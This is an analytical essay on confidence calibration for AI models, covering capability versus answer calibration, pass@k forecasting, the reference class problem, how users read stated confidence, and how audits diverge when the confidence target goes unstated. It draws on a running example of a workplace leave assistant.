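How much the variance matters depends on how often success rates are near the middle. Yang and colleagues report the capability loss of an estimator that picks its confidence at random, which equals 1/3 minus the average variance. From this, the average variance works out to between 0.01 and 0.12 for their three models on seven sets of questions, and below 0.06 in 14 of the 21 combinations. It would be 0.25 if every success rate were 50%, and about 0.05 if every success rate were 5% or 95%. Yang and colleagues stress that success rates spanned the whole range,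 but in most of these combinations a question like the one in the example was unusual.

### The ideal confidence in a response

Yang and colleagues also claim that the best capability confidence is μ(x), which can be any number from 0 to 1, whereas the best response confidence is always exactly 0 or 1. To prove this, they minimize (s − C)² separately for each answer, which gives s = C, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

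This is true only for an estimator that already knows whether the answer is correct. A forecaster who knew tomorrow's weather would also say only 0% or 100%, but 30% can still be a good forecast for anyone else. With less information, the best confidence is the probability that the answer is correct given the information available. If an estimator sees only the question, that probability is μ(x). The theorem about the two losses implies that μ(x) is then ideal by both standards, since the expected response loss is lowest where the capability loss is zero.

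Most estimators of answer confidence see the answer but cannot be sure whether it is right. Suppose the model with the 0.6 success rate gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and a reviewer approves 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. About 84% of the approved answers are right, compared with 17% of the others. If the reviewer states 0.84 for the approved answers and 0.17 for the others, the average response loss falls from 0.24 to 0.134. However, these numbers are worse estimates of the model's competence than a constant 0.6, and they raise the average capability loss from 0 to 0.106. This rise equals the fall in response loss because capability calibration counts everything the reviewer learned about a particular answer as error.

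This objection does not affect Yang and colleagues' practical advice to use capability calibration for forecasting a model's accuracy before it answers and response calibration for assessing an answer it has given.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

Developers often let a model attempt a problem several times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so a success rate of 0.6 gives 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.974 for four attempts. The outcome of a single attempt is a poor substitute for μ, because the attempt fails 40% of the time and the forecast is then 0 for any number of attempts.

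Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They also trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that estimates μ(x) from the language model's internal activity as it processes the question. The average squared errors for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Basis of the forecast | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
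|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured success rate | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0005 |
| Whether one answer was correct | 0.0542 | 0.0884 | 0.1251 | 0.1536 |
| The probe | 0.0471 | 0.0417 | 0.0265 | 0.0134 |

The results for the other two models were similar, except that for one of them the probe was slightly worse at pass@1.

The near-zero errors for the measured success rate are almost guaranteed, because that forecast only applies the formula. The forecast from one answer is also a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues use it to represent perfect response confidence, which is fair only if the ideal is always 0 or 1. A probe trained on one marked answer per question would also be estimating μ(x), though from noisier data. More interestingly, an estimate that takes little compute and uses only the question usually gave a better forecast than the outcome of one attempt.

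Success rates can also help a developer decide which questions should get more attempts. Suppose two questions have success rates of 0.95 and 0.30, and there is enough money for four attempts. Two attempts at each would solve 0.9975 + 0.51 ≈ 1.51 questions on average. One attempt at the easy question and three at the hard one would solve 0.95 + 0.657 ≈ 1.61. The rule is to give the next attempt to the question where it is most likely to produce the first success. For a question with success rate μ that has already been given j attempts, that chance is μ(1 − μ)^j.

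In Yang and colleagues' test with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, allocating attempts by the measured success rates solved the most problems at every budget. The probe always did better than giving every question the same number of attempts, and the model's own written confidence did about as well as the probe. Response confidence is unsuitable for allocating attempts because the model must first generate an answer to assess.

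Both calculations count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so they are useful only when something, such as a program's tests, can identify the correct attempt. An employee who received both "sixteen weeks" and "twelve weeks" would not know how long she could stay at home.

### Estimating competence before answering

A system can save a lot of computation by estimating its competence before it answers, because it can then search for documents, reason at length or pass the question to a larger model only when necessary. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes U(x), the uncertainty about a question, from U(x, y), the uncertainty about a particular answer to it.

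The paper's simplest signal is P(YES), the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer a question accurately. The model does not have to generate any text. The paper's main method, *Internal Confidence*, calculates this probability at several layers of the model and several positions in the prompt, then averages the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last position. Neither method requires training.

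For Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, P(YES) had an AUROC of 0.65 on trivia, 0.61 on science questions and 0.53 on school mathematics. Internal Confidence did about the same on trivia and science. Chen and colleagues report that Internal Confidence outperformed several other methods overall, but both signals were unreliable for this model.

Chen and colleagues also define "can answer" differently from Yang and colleagues. A question lies within a model's *knowledge boundary* if the model answers it correctly when it always chooses the most likely next token, which gives the same answer every time. Suppose that under random sampling the assistant answers "sixteen weeks" 40% of the time, "twelve weeks" 35% and "ten weeks" 25%, and that it answers "sixteen weeks" when it always chooses the most likely token. The question is inside the boundary if sixteen weeks is correct,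 even though μ(x) is only 0.40, and outside it if twelve weeks is correct, even though μ(x) is 0.35. They call their definition a pragmatic heuristic and prefer it because it is fast and reproducible.

Prompts about competence also vary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the prompt "Do you know the answer to the following question?", with instructions to reply "Yes" if the model knows and is sure, and "No" if it does not know or is unsure. A model with a success rate of 0.6 could reasonably reply "No" to this prompt and "Yes" when asked whether it is capable of answering.

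Yang and colleagues asked models to write the probability that they would answer a question correctly, and the quality of these estimates varied greatly. Gpt-oss-20b had a capability loss of 0.12 on trivia and 0.02 on MATH-500. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-8B had a loss of 0.47, worse than the 0.31 that random numbers would have scored. Correcting its numbers using marked examples reduced the loss to 0.03, but the model probably gets nearly all of these questions wrong, in which case stating a low number every time would also score well. The probe was generally the best method for Qwen3-8B and for Olmo-3-7B, the third model, while written confidence was best for gpt-oss-20b. Measuring agreement among several samples makes little sense before answering because it takes more computation than the answer itself.

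### What a record of 88% implies for one question

Nobody will ask the assistant the employee's question a hundred times and mark the answers before she plans her leave. An estimate of its competence has to come from its record on other questions, but her question belongs to many classes, and the record can be different in each. Suppose that she works part time and that the developers have these figures:

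| Class that includes her question | Questions marked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All leave questions | 1,000 | 88% |
| Questions about parental leave | 200 | 80% |
| Leave questions from part-time staff | 150 | 92% |
| Questions about parental leave from part-time staff | 12 | 75% |

All four percentages are accurate, but they do not determine the probability for her question. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Choosing the narrowest class does not solve it, because nine correct answers out of twelve leave a margin of error of about 25 points, compared with 2 points for all leave questions. If the developers keep adding details about her and her question, the class will eventually contain only her question and have no record.

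Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability besides frequency, including degrees of belief. In medicine, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should constrain that belief, which brings back the reference class problem. Similarly, if a developer describes "88%" as the model's degree of belief about one case, somebody still has to decide which record it should match.

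Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as fundamental. On this view, "80%" is incomplete until we add the information it is conditional on, as in "80%, given that the question is about parental leave". A complete confidence statement has the form P(target | information). Writing the four percentages this way removes the apparent conflict among them, but Hájek accepts that we still have to decide which one to rely on.

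Expected accuracy is defined over repeated attempts at the same question, but estimating it in use still requires a choice of reference class. Developers can measure it in a test, where they know the correct answers. In use, an estimator has to infer μ(x) from results on other questions, some of which will influence the estimate more than others. A probe learns in training which similarities between questions to use, which makes its choice of reference class harder to inspect.

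Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for a single individual. For example, the assistant's developers could check its confidence separately for parental leave, part-time staff and every other class with enough data, and adjust it wherever it did not match its past accuracy. The employee would probably get a better estimate than a constant 88%, though not one that is uniquely correct for her.

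### Knowledge limits

A system's record covers only the questions it was tested on, and a new question may be unlike any of them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this in its principle of *knowledge limits*. The principle is that a system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for "and when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output".

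They illustrate the two conditions with a system that identifies bird species. If a user gives it a picture of an apple, the request is outside its domain, and it should reply that it cannot find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the request is within its domain, but the system's confidence in the most likely species may fall below its threshold.

NIST's August 2020 draft, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems*, had "or" in place of this "and". Read literally, the draft would have allowed the system to call the apple a cardinal as long as it was 97% confident. Such a mistake is quite possible because many classifiers divide all their probability among a fixed list of categories. If every category is a bird, the 97% is at best the probability that the picture shows a cardinal, assuming it shows one of those birds.

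To decide whether a question is within scope, we need a specification, a list of approved uses or a description of the tests, not the correct answer. Phillips and colleagues also include cases that a system has not been approved to handle, and people decide what to approve. A company's lawyers might forbid the assistant to answer tax questions even if it would get them right. It may still be unclear whether a question falls under the rule. For example, an employee who asks for time off to look after a grandchild may or may not be asking about parental leave. But the probability that her question is within scope is different from the probability that the assistant can answer it.

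Scope is harder to define for general-purpose language models, which are not designed for a fixed list of questions. One can still ask whether anyone has tested a model and its confidence on material similar to the question at hand. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five confidence signals in models that answer questions about sound recordings. On general tests of understanding and reasoning, signals based on comparing the meanings of several answers, or on the model checking its own answer, consistently outperformed token probabilities. On tests involving imagined sounds or unanswerable questions, the best signal depended much more on the model and the test. A developer who chose a signal using only the general tests could therefore pick a poor one for unanswerable questions.

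Kadavath and colleagues' value heads had a similar weakness. A head trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident about school mathematics problems. When they added arithmetic, programming and word completion to its training, it became overconfident about the mathematics problems, which it still had not been trained on.

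## How people read a confidence that names no target

An employee who reads "Sixteen weeks. 95% confident" has to decide what the 95% refers to. Studies of stated confidence usually measure whether people trust or follow it, not what they think it means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked about the meaning directly. They interviewed eight chatbot users, then surveyed 1,000 people and ran an experiment with 5,151.

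### What the interviewees took confidence to mean

The eight interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI daily or weekly. In March 2025 they looked at mock-ups of a chatbot discussing the side effects of a medicine. One reply had high confidence and the other low, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "reliable sources agree".

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the response was correct. Others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One 17-year-old said it gave him the idea that the reply was "100% accurate to what the source said". A 23-year-old thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their reading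 during the interview.

Readers who take a stated confidence as the chance that the response is correct are reading it as answer confidence. Those who take it as the share of the response based on the source are reading it as something close to support. Others take it as the share of the response that is accurate, which can be very different from the chance that the whole response is right, as in the earlier example of a response with ten claims. Some take it to mean "already checked", which is a belief about what the system did before it responded, not a probability.

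Eight interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues give no counts, and counts would reveal little. If one person in a random sample of eight held a reading, the share of all users who held it could plausibly range from under 1% to just over half. The interviews may also have missed some readings. A random sample of eight would miss a reading held by a tenth of users 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This sample was not random, and it included nobody aged 30 or over.

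Interviewees may also have picked up some of their readings from the mock-ups. After discussing the plain labels and percentages, they read in a later design that the confidence rating depended on the quality of the sources. Someone who then changed their interpretation may have been responding sensibly to new information. The rain surveys had an official definition to compare people's readings with, but nobody had defined the mock chatbot's 85%, so no reading of it was strictly wrong.

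### What each reading does to a decision

Suppose the employee can find out her true entitlement by calling the personnel office, which takes half an hour. If she doesn't call and the answer is wrong, she will spend five hours rearranging childcare. Calling is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 10%, since 0.10 × 5 hours is half an hour. If a mistake would take up 20 hours of her time, calling is worthwhile above 2.5%. The actual chance of a mistake is 22%, so she should call in both cases.

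| Her reading of "95% confident" | Chance of a mistake, as she sees it | Calls if a mistake costs 5 hours | Calls if it costs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has a 95% chance of being correct | 5% | No | Yes |
| The answer is 95% accurate | A small error, at most | Probably not | Probably not |
| The answer is 95% faithful to its source | Depends on the document | Only if she doubts the document | Probably, unless she is sure of the document |
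| The system has already checked | Close to zero | No | No |

She would most naturally read the figure as a 95% chance that the answer is correct, and that reading still leads her to skip a call worth making when a mistake would lose her five hours. She understands the percentage, but in this example it measures support for the answer rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

The "95% accurate" reading makes the possible error look small. "Sixteen weeks" is a single claim, so "95% accurate" can only mean that it is nearly right, which suggests an error of a few days. If the assistant has used an old policy and the current one grants twelve weeks, the error is four weeks. People who think a 30% chance of rain means it will rain for 30% of the time also mistake a chance for an amount.

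For this assistant, the reading about the source is correct. It could prompt her to ask whether the policy is current, which is what she most needs to find out. But if she assumes that the company's documents are up to date, she will again put the chance of a mistake at 5%.

"Already checked" is the most dangerous reading when the stakes are high, because it gives her no reason to call, however serious a mistake would be. Warren and colleagues similarly note that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct".

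### The survey and the experiment

The May 2025 survey asked US adults who used AI at least monthly how they checked chatbots' answers, but not what they thought confidence meant. Of the respondents, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for further information online or read the sources the chatbot provided.

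In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's correct or incorrect reply about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw no indicator of reliability. The others saw one of five: a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

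The indicators had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of replies with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those with low confidence at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their ratings of correct and incorrect replies differed by about the same amount, so participants were not good at spotting mistakes themselves.

Someone who took the low percentage, 30%, as the chance that the reply was correct, and believed it, should have rated the reply below the middle of the scale. But replies with low confidence averaged 3.62, between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". That average covers all four indicators that expressed confidence, not only the percentage, though the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly among them. Participants may have ignored the indicator, read it as something other than a chance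 of being correct, or trusted their own judgment more. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody asked participants what the indicator meant.

Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust, though the differences were small (0.13 standard deviations below labels and 0.16 below source icons).

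Participants then learned whether the reply was correct and rated their trust again. This time the type of indicator made no significant difference, but trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher after correct replies than after incorrect ones. That makes sense if the confidence is about the answer, because someone who knows whether the answer is correct no longer needs a probability that it is.

But the question was how much participants would trust "the responses from this AI chatbot", which is closer to a question about its competence. Confidence should still have mattered, because a chatbot that states 30% confidence in its wrong answers is more useful than one that states 85%. There was some sign that it did. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, and Warren and colleagues report that confident mistakes caused especially large falls.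 However, high confidence had tended to raise trust beforehand, so trust had further to fall.

Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the indicator's effects may have been smaller because participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose by ignoring it. People who have to act on advice may be more attentive.

### Following confidence into mistakes

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After choosing an answer alone, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system, with an Italian phrase meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were correct.

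In eight puzzles, the system had high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. In seven puzzles this was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five puzzles had moderate confidence. People whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it when the system's confidence was low, and accepted it more often than they rejected it when confidence was high.

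Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated". Calibration normally allows for mistakes, but the "calibrated" set in this experiment always paired high confidence with correct answers and low confidence with wrong ones. Across all 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the labels matched whether the answer was correct eight times and failed to match seven times, so they were almost useless as a guide, but participants still followed them. The exact size of the effect is less certain because the two sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

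The label "The system is highly confident" also names no target. But a puzzle has one correct answer, no source document and no later task, so the label could hardly refer to anything except whether the suggested answer is right. The workplace assistant's 95% could refer to several things. If it measures how well the document supports the answer, and the employee follows it as people followed the labels, even an accurate score will mislead her whenever the document is out of date.

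### Confidence that people infer from the text

People also judge how likely an answer is to be correct when the system states no confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by current standards. The two experiments had 301 participants in total.

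Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their judgments had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The second experiment varied the explanations. Participants gave the lowest probabilities when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher ones when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it wrote "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised these probabilities but did not help participants identify mistakes. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only the answer and how sure it was.

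Ambiguity about the target cannot explain much of this, because the question was about the probability that the answer was correct, and the models' hedges were explicitly about the answer too ("I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). So even if the target were specified, a long, fluent account of the leave policy might still make the employee more confident than she should be.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its internal confidence, by selecting the responses where it did. People's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked the expertise to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

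### Does changing the target change what people do?

An experiment to measure the effect of the target would have to show everyone the same reply and percentage, and vary only what the percentage refers to. One group might read "95% likely to be correct", another "95% supported by the document", and a third "95% confident". No such experiment has come to light, although one may exist in the large psychological literature on advice. The effect could be hard to detect. If it were as small as the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy in Warren's experiment, each group would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of finding it.

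Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees designs that differed only in whether they called a percentage "confidence", "reliability" or "certainty". The researchers do not report whether the word changed what people thought the number meant.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, come closest to comparing two targets. They asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, education and job whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Some had help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. One group saw the system's confidence in each prediction, which is answer confidence. Another saw its overall accuracy along with its "accuracy for similar individuals", a measure of its strengths and weaknesses. That measure is competence confidence, based on the system's record with similar cases.

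People without the system made correct judgments 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only its predictions did so 79.0% of the time. The figure was 82.5% for people who saw its confidence and 81.5% for those who saw its accuracy on similar people. Both of these groups did significantly better than people without the system, but the one-point difference between them is well within the margin of error.

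Behzad and colleagues conclude that information about strengths and weaknesses helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did, but their evidence is weak. When the system was wrong but its number was above 80%, the odds that people followed it were 2.8 times as high with confidence as with predictions alone, and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar people. When it was wrong and its number was below 80%, the odds were 0.61 times those with predictions alone for confidence, and 0.55 times for accuracy. People followed wrong predictions less with the accuracy figure than with confidence in both cases, but neither difference is statistically significant.

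Behzad's experiment also does not isolate the effect of the target. The two numbers for a prediction usually differed, and the researchers ensured only that both were above 80% or both below it. Participants learned after every judgment whether they had been right, so they could discover how useful the numbers were without understanding what the numbers meant. The employee is unlikely to get such feedback, since most people ask about parental leave only a few times in their lives.

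In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) varied which part of a reply the uncertainty referred to. They had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model whose replies were wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, a second saw a score for each step of its argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

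Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for the whole reply or for each step did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less of their own checking, such as searching the web or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers.

People may have agreed more because they thought the model had approved the words it left unhighlighted, much as Warren's interviewee thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked. The experiment does not test this. The word scores came from token probabilities, the other scores were numbers that the model wrote, and each group saw a different kind of display. The differences between the groups therefore cannot be attributed to the target alone, although Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably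 argue that this setup reflects how such systems work in practice.

In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". So small changes in wording can affect behaviour, even when neither version names a target.

### Deciding how much to check

The target may matter less than all this suggests if people mainly use confidence to decide how much to check. One of Warren's interviewees said it would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants described similar rules. One became very sceptical when the model's confidence was below 50%, another investigated answers below 45, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40. None of these rules depends on knowing exactly what the number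 refers to. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when an AI system expressed high certainty, but the kind of explanation they received made no difference.

A rule like this can work whatever the target is, if low numbers tend to go with mistakes and the user can learn where to set the cutoff. Both conditions held fairly well in Behzad's experiment, where half of the system's mistakes came with low numbers and people got feedback after every judgment. That may be why confidence numbers with two different targets helped about equally.

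The first condition fails for the workplace assistant in the most important case, when the policy it reads is out of date. The support score stays high if the assistant reads last year's policy accurately, so no cutoff on that score will prompt the employee to check whether the policy is still in force.

The target also affects which check is useful. The employee can check whether the assistant misread the document by reading it, whether the document is out of date by calling the personnel office, and whether the filing failed by looking for her request in the personnel system. Reading the chatbot's own sources was among the most common checks in Warren's survey. But if the employee confirms that the cited policy grants sixteen weeks, she has verified only that the policy supports the answer, which adds at most four percentage points to her chance of being right.

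## How audits go wrong when the target is unstated

Checking answers only against their sources can mislead an auditor as well as an employee. An audit compares stated confidence with an outcome. If nobody has said what the confidence refers to, the auditor has to choose which outcome to use.

### One set of replies, three audits

Suppose the workplace assistant gives 1,000 replies like the one about sixteen weeks, each marked 95% confident. The documents support 950 of the answers, 780 answers are correct, and 702 replies end in a properly filed request.

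| Outcome the auditor counts | Replies that pass | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document supports the answer | 950 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The answer is correct | 780 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| The assistant files the request properly | 702 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The gap is the difference between 0.95 and the share of replies that pass. AUROC is 0.5 in every row, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would miss the gap.

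Suppose the vendor checks each answer against its document and reports that the assistant's confidence is perfectly calibrated. An auditor working for the company then checks each answer with the personnel office and reports that the assistant is overconfident by 17 points. Both measurements are careful and honestly reported, but if both parties label their result only "calibration error", a reader will conclude that one of them is wrong. A bigger sample would not reconcile the results. The auditor's 78% already has a margin of error of less than 3 points, and more replies would only make both estimates more precise.

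They could find the cause by comparing their marks reply by reply. In this example they disagree on 170 to 190 replies, depending on how many of the 20 lucky answers agree with the wrong document. The assistant used the wrong document in all of these replies, and the vendor gave the more favourable mark in nearly all of them. Careless marking would produce disagreements in both directions, including among replies that used the right document.

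The dispute may continue even if both sides agree to count correct answers, because the gap will again be zero if the vendor tests the assistant only with the current policy.

This vendor and auditor are invented, but researchers have also compared confidence with the wrong outcome. Li, Yu and colleagues judged web-search agents' confidence in single steps by the outcome of the whole episode.

A developer who corrects the number for one use can also make it wrong for another. If the assistant starts displaying 78%, its confidence in the answer will be calibrated. But a program that uses the same number to decide whether a document supports an answer will get a figure 17 points too low.

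### A threshold that works for one target only

Companies often use confidence to decide which replies a person should review. Suppose the assistant now gives 800 replies a confidence of 0.98 and 200 replies a confidence of 0.83. The average is still 0.95, and both numbers are calibrated for support. The company wants at most 5% of the replies it sends without review to be wrong. The vendor recommends a threshold of 0.95, so the 800 replies at 0.98 are sent without review. The documents support 784 of them, so the failure rate for support is 2%.

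If the assistant uses the wrong document as often in unreviewed replies as in the others, the share of correct answers among them is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.804, so almost 20% are wrong, about four times what the company allows.

Raising the threshold will not help much. Even perfect reading would raise the share only to 82%, so no threshold on this score can get the company to 95%. The company needs information about the documents, such as their dates, and the score contains none.

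### Adding signals together

Some systems combine several signals into one score, and then even the developer may not know which outcome the score should match. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, describes a retrieval system that uses a pooled score to decide whether to keep searching. After each answer, it computes

confidence = α × S₁ + β × S₂ + γ × S₃

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. S₁ is the model's certainty, measured by the average token probability or, for models that do not reveal their token probabilities, by the share of three sampled answers that agree. S₂ is the similarity between the answer and the passages, which is meant to indicate support. S₃ is the variance of the passages' relevance scores, on the theory that widely spread scores mean the search has separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. If the total is below 0.6, the system retrieves five more passages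 and answers again, for up to three rounds.

A weighted sum can give the same result for very different replies, so the employee can't tell from the total what is in doubt. Suppose certainty, support and retrieval are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, and so do 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. In the first case the assistant has probably found the wrong document, and the employee should call the personnel office. In the second there is moderate doubt about all three, and no single check would remove it.

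Kamthan's own weights are 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, chosen by hand after testing each signal alone. The tests used 200 questions for each combination of model and question set. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and TriviaQA questions usually need only one. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model and questions | Pooled score | Certainty alone | Similarity alone | Variance alone |
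|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 |

The pooled score did worse than certainty alone in all four rows, but Kamthan does not say whether the two columns are based on the same answers.

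In all these figures, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer after minor tidying, so "Wichita, Kansas" is wrong if the reference is "Wichita". Kamthan concludes that similarity is the wrong tool for checking whether passages support a short answer, because a two-word answer and a hundred-word passage differ too much in length to compare. That may be right, but the experiment tested only whether similarity predicts a match with the reference, and a passage can support an answer that doesn't match. The exact-match criterion may also have contributed to the below-chance results for Claude Haiku, since a longer answer is likely to resemble the passage more and to match the reference less.

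The score is a weighted sum limited to between 0 and 1, which does not make it a probability. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so with the published weights the score cannot exceed 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.81. Kamthan reports a score of 0.83 for one question, so the experiments probably used a different version of the formula from the printed one.

When a model does not reveal its token probabilities, the printed version's decision also depends on only one of its three signals, agreement among the samples. With three samples, agreement can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The total is at most 0.58 if two samples match and at least 0.70 if all three do, so the threshold of 0.6 tests only whether all three agree.

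The score still separated good answers from bad ones in some of the tests. With Claude Haiku on TriviaQA, 57.6% of the 139 answers at or above the threshold matched the reference, and none of the 61 below it did. But across the four tests, between 35 and 58% of the answers at or above the threshold matched, so a reader who took a score of 0.6 or more as the probability of a match would have been too confident in all four.

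Pooling can work well if the developer fits the weights to a stated outcome. Joren and colleagues did this when they combined a sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to predict mistakes, and Kamthan suggests learning the weights in future work. The combined score then has a target that an auditor can check it against. It still doesn't show which component is weak, so it is more useful for deciding whether to check an answer than for deciding which part to check.

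### Multiplying probabilities

Multiplication has a different use, which is to find the chance that several things all go right. Suppose a request needs the right document, an accurate reading and a successful submission, which happen in 80%, 95% and 90% of cases respectively. If they are independent, the probability that all three happen is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684.

If the three faults are not independent, the probability that a request has none of them can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80. Out of 100 requests, 20 have the wrong document, 5 a misreading and 10 a failed submission. If no request has more than one fault, 35 have a fault and 65 have none. If all the misreadings and failed submissions happen to requests that already have the wrong document, only those 20 have a fault and 80 have none.

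The product is exact, without any assumption of independence, when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone right:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The 0.95 and 0.90 for the employee's request are of this kind, since each assumes that the step before it went right. Multiplying them by 0.80 again gives 0.684, the chance that every step goes right. Task confidence is slightly higher, at 0.702, because the task also succeeds when the assistant has the wrong document, gets the answer right by luck and then files properly (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.018).

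When an agent takes many steps, the chance that a given step is right can be far from the chance that the whole task succeeds. If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.36 if the steps are independent, and could be anything from 0 to 0.95 if they are not. Even the exact chance of making no mistakes can differ from the chance of success, because an agent can recover from a mistake, or do every step correctly and still leave out a necessary one.

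An auditor should not multiply several estimates of the same event. If three checks each give an answer a 0.9 chance of being correct, the combined chance is still about 0.9 if the checks rely on the same evidence, and may be well above that if they rely on separate evidence. Multiplying the estimates would give 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which is too low. The auditor therefore has to know whether the numbers refer to one event or several before combining them.

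### Keeping the parts separate

A system can avoid some of these problems by reporting the components of its confidence separately. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes this in a design for software that supervises agents. The design represents confidence as eight numbers, which cover the clarity of the request, the adequacy of the context, the quality of the data, the model's calibration, the evidence about the service that does the work, certainty about policy, checks during the run, and how recent the information is. It keeps all eight so that a single total cannot hide a weak component.

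The eight numbers in the example run from 0.84 to 1.00, and the system proceeds with a warning because the model and data components are below their warning levels. The plain average is 0.92, which would meet the sample request's 0.90 requirement without a warning.

For systems that need a single number, Sharma and Shah suggest a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, while three components of 0.7 give 0.70. An ordinary average would give 0.70 in both cases, so the geometric mean penalizes a weak component more, but three components of 0.62 would also give 0.62. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that the formula counts evidence twice if two components rely on the same source, and that a simple product over many steps can mislead. They leave the detailed rules to a later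 document, which they have not yet published.

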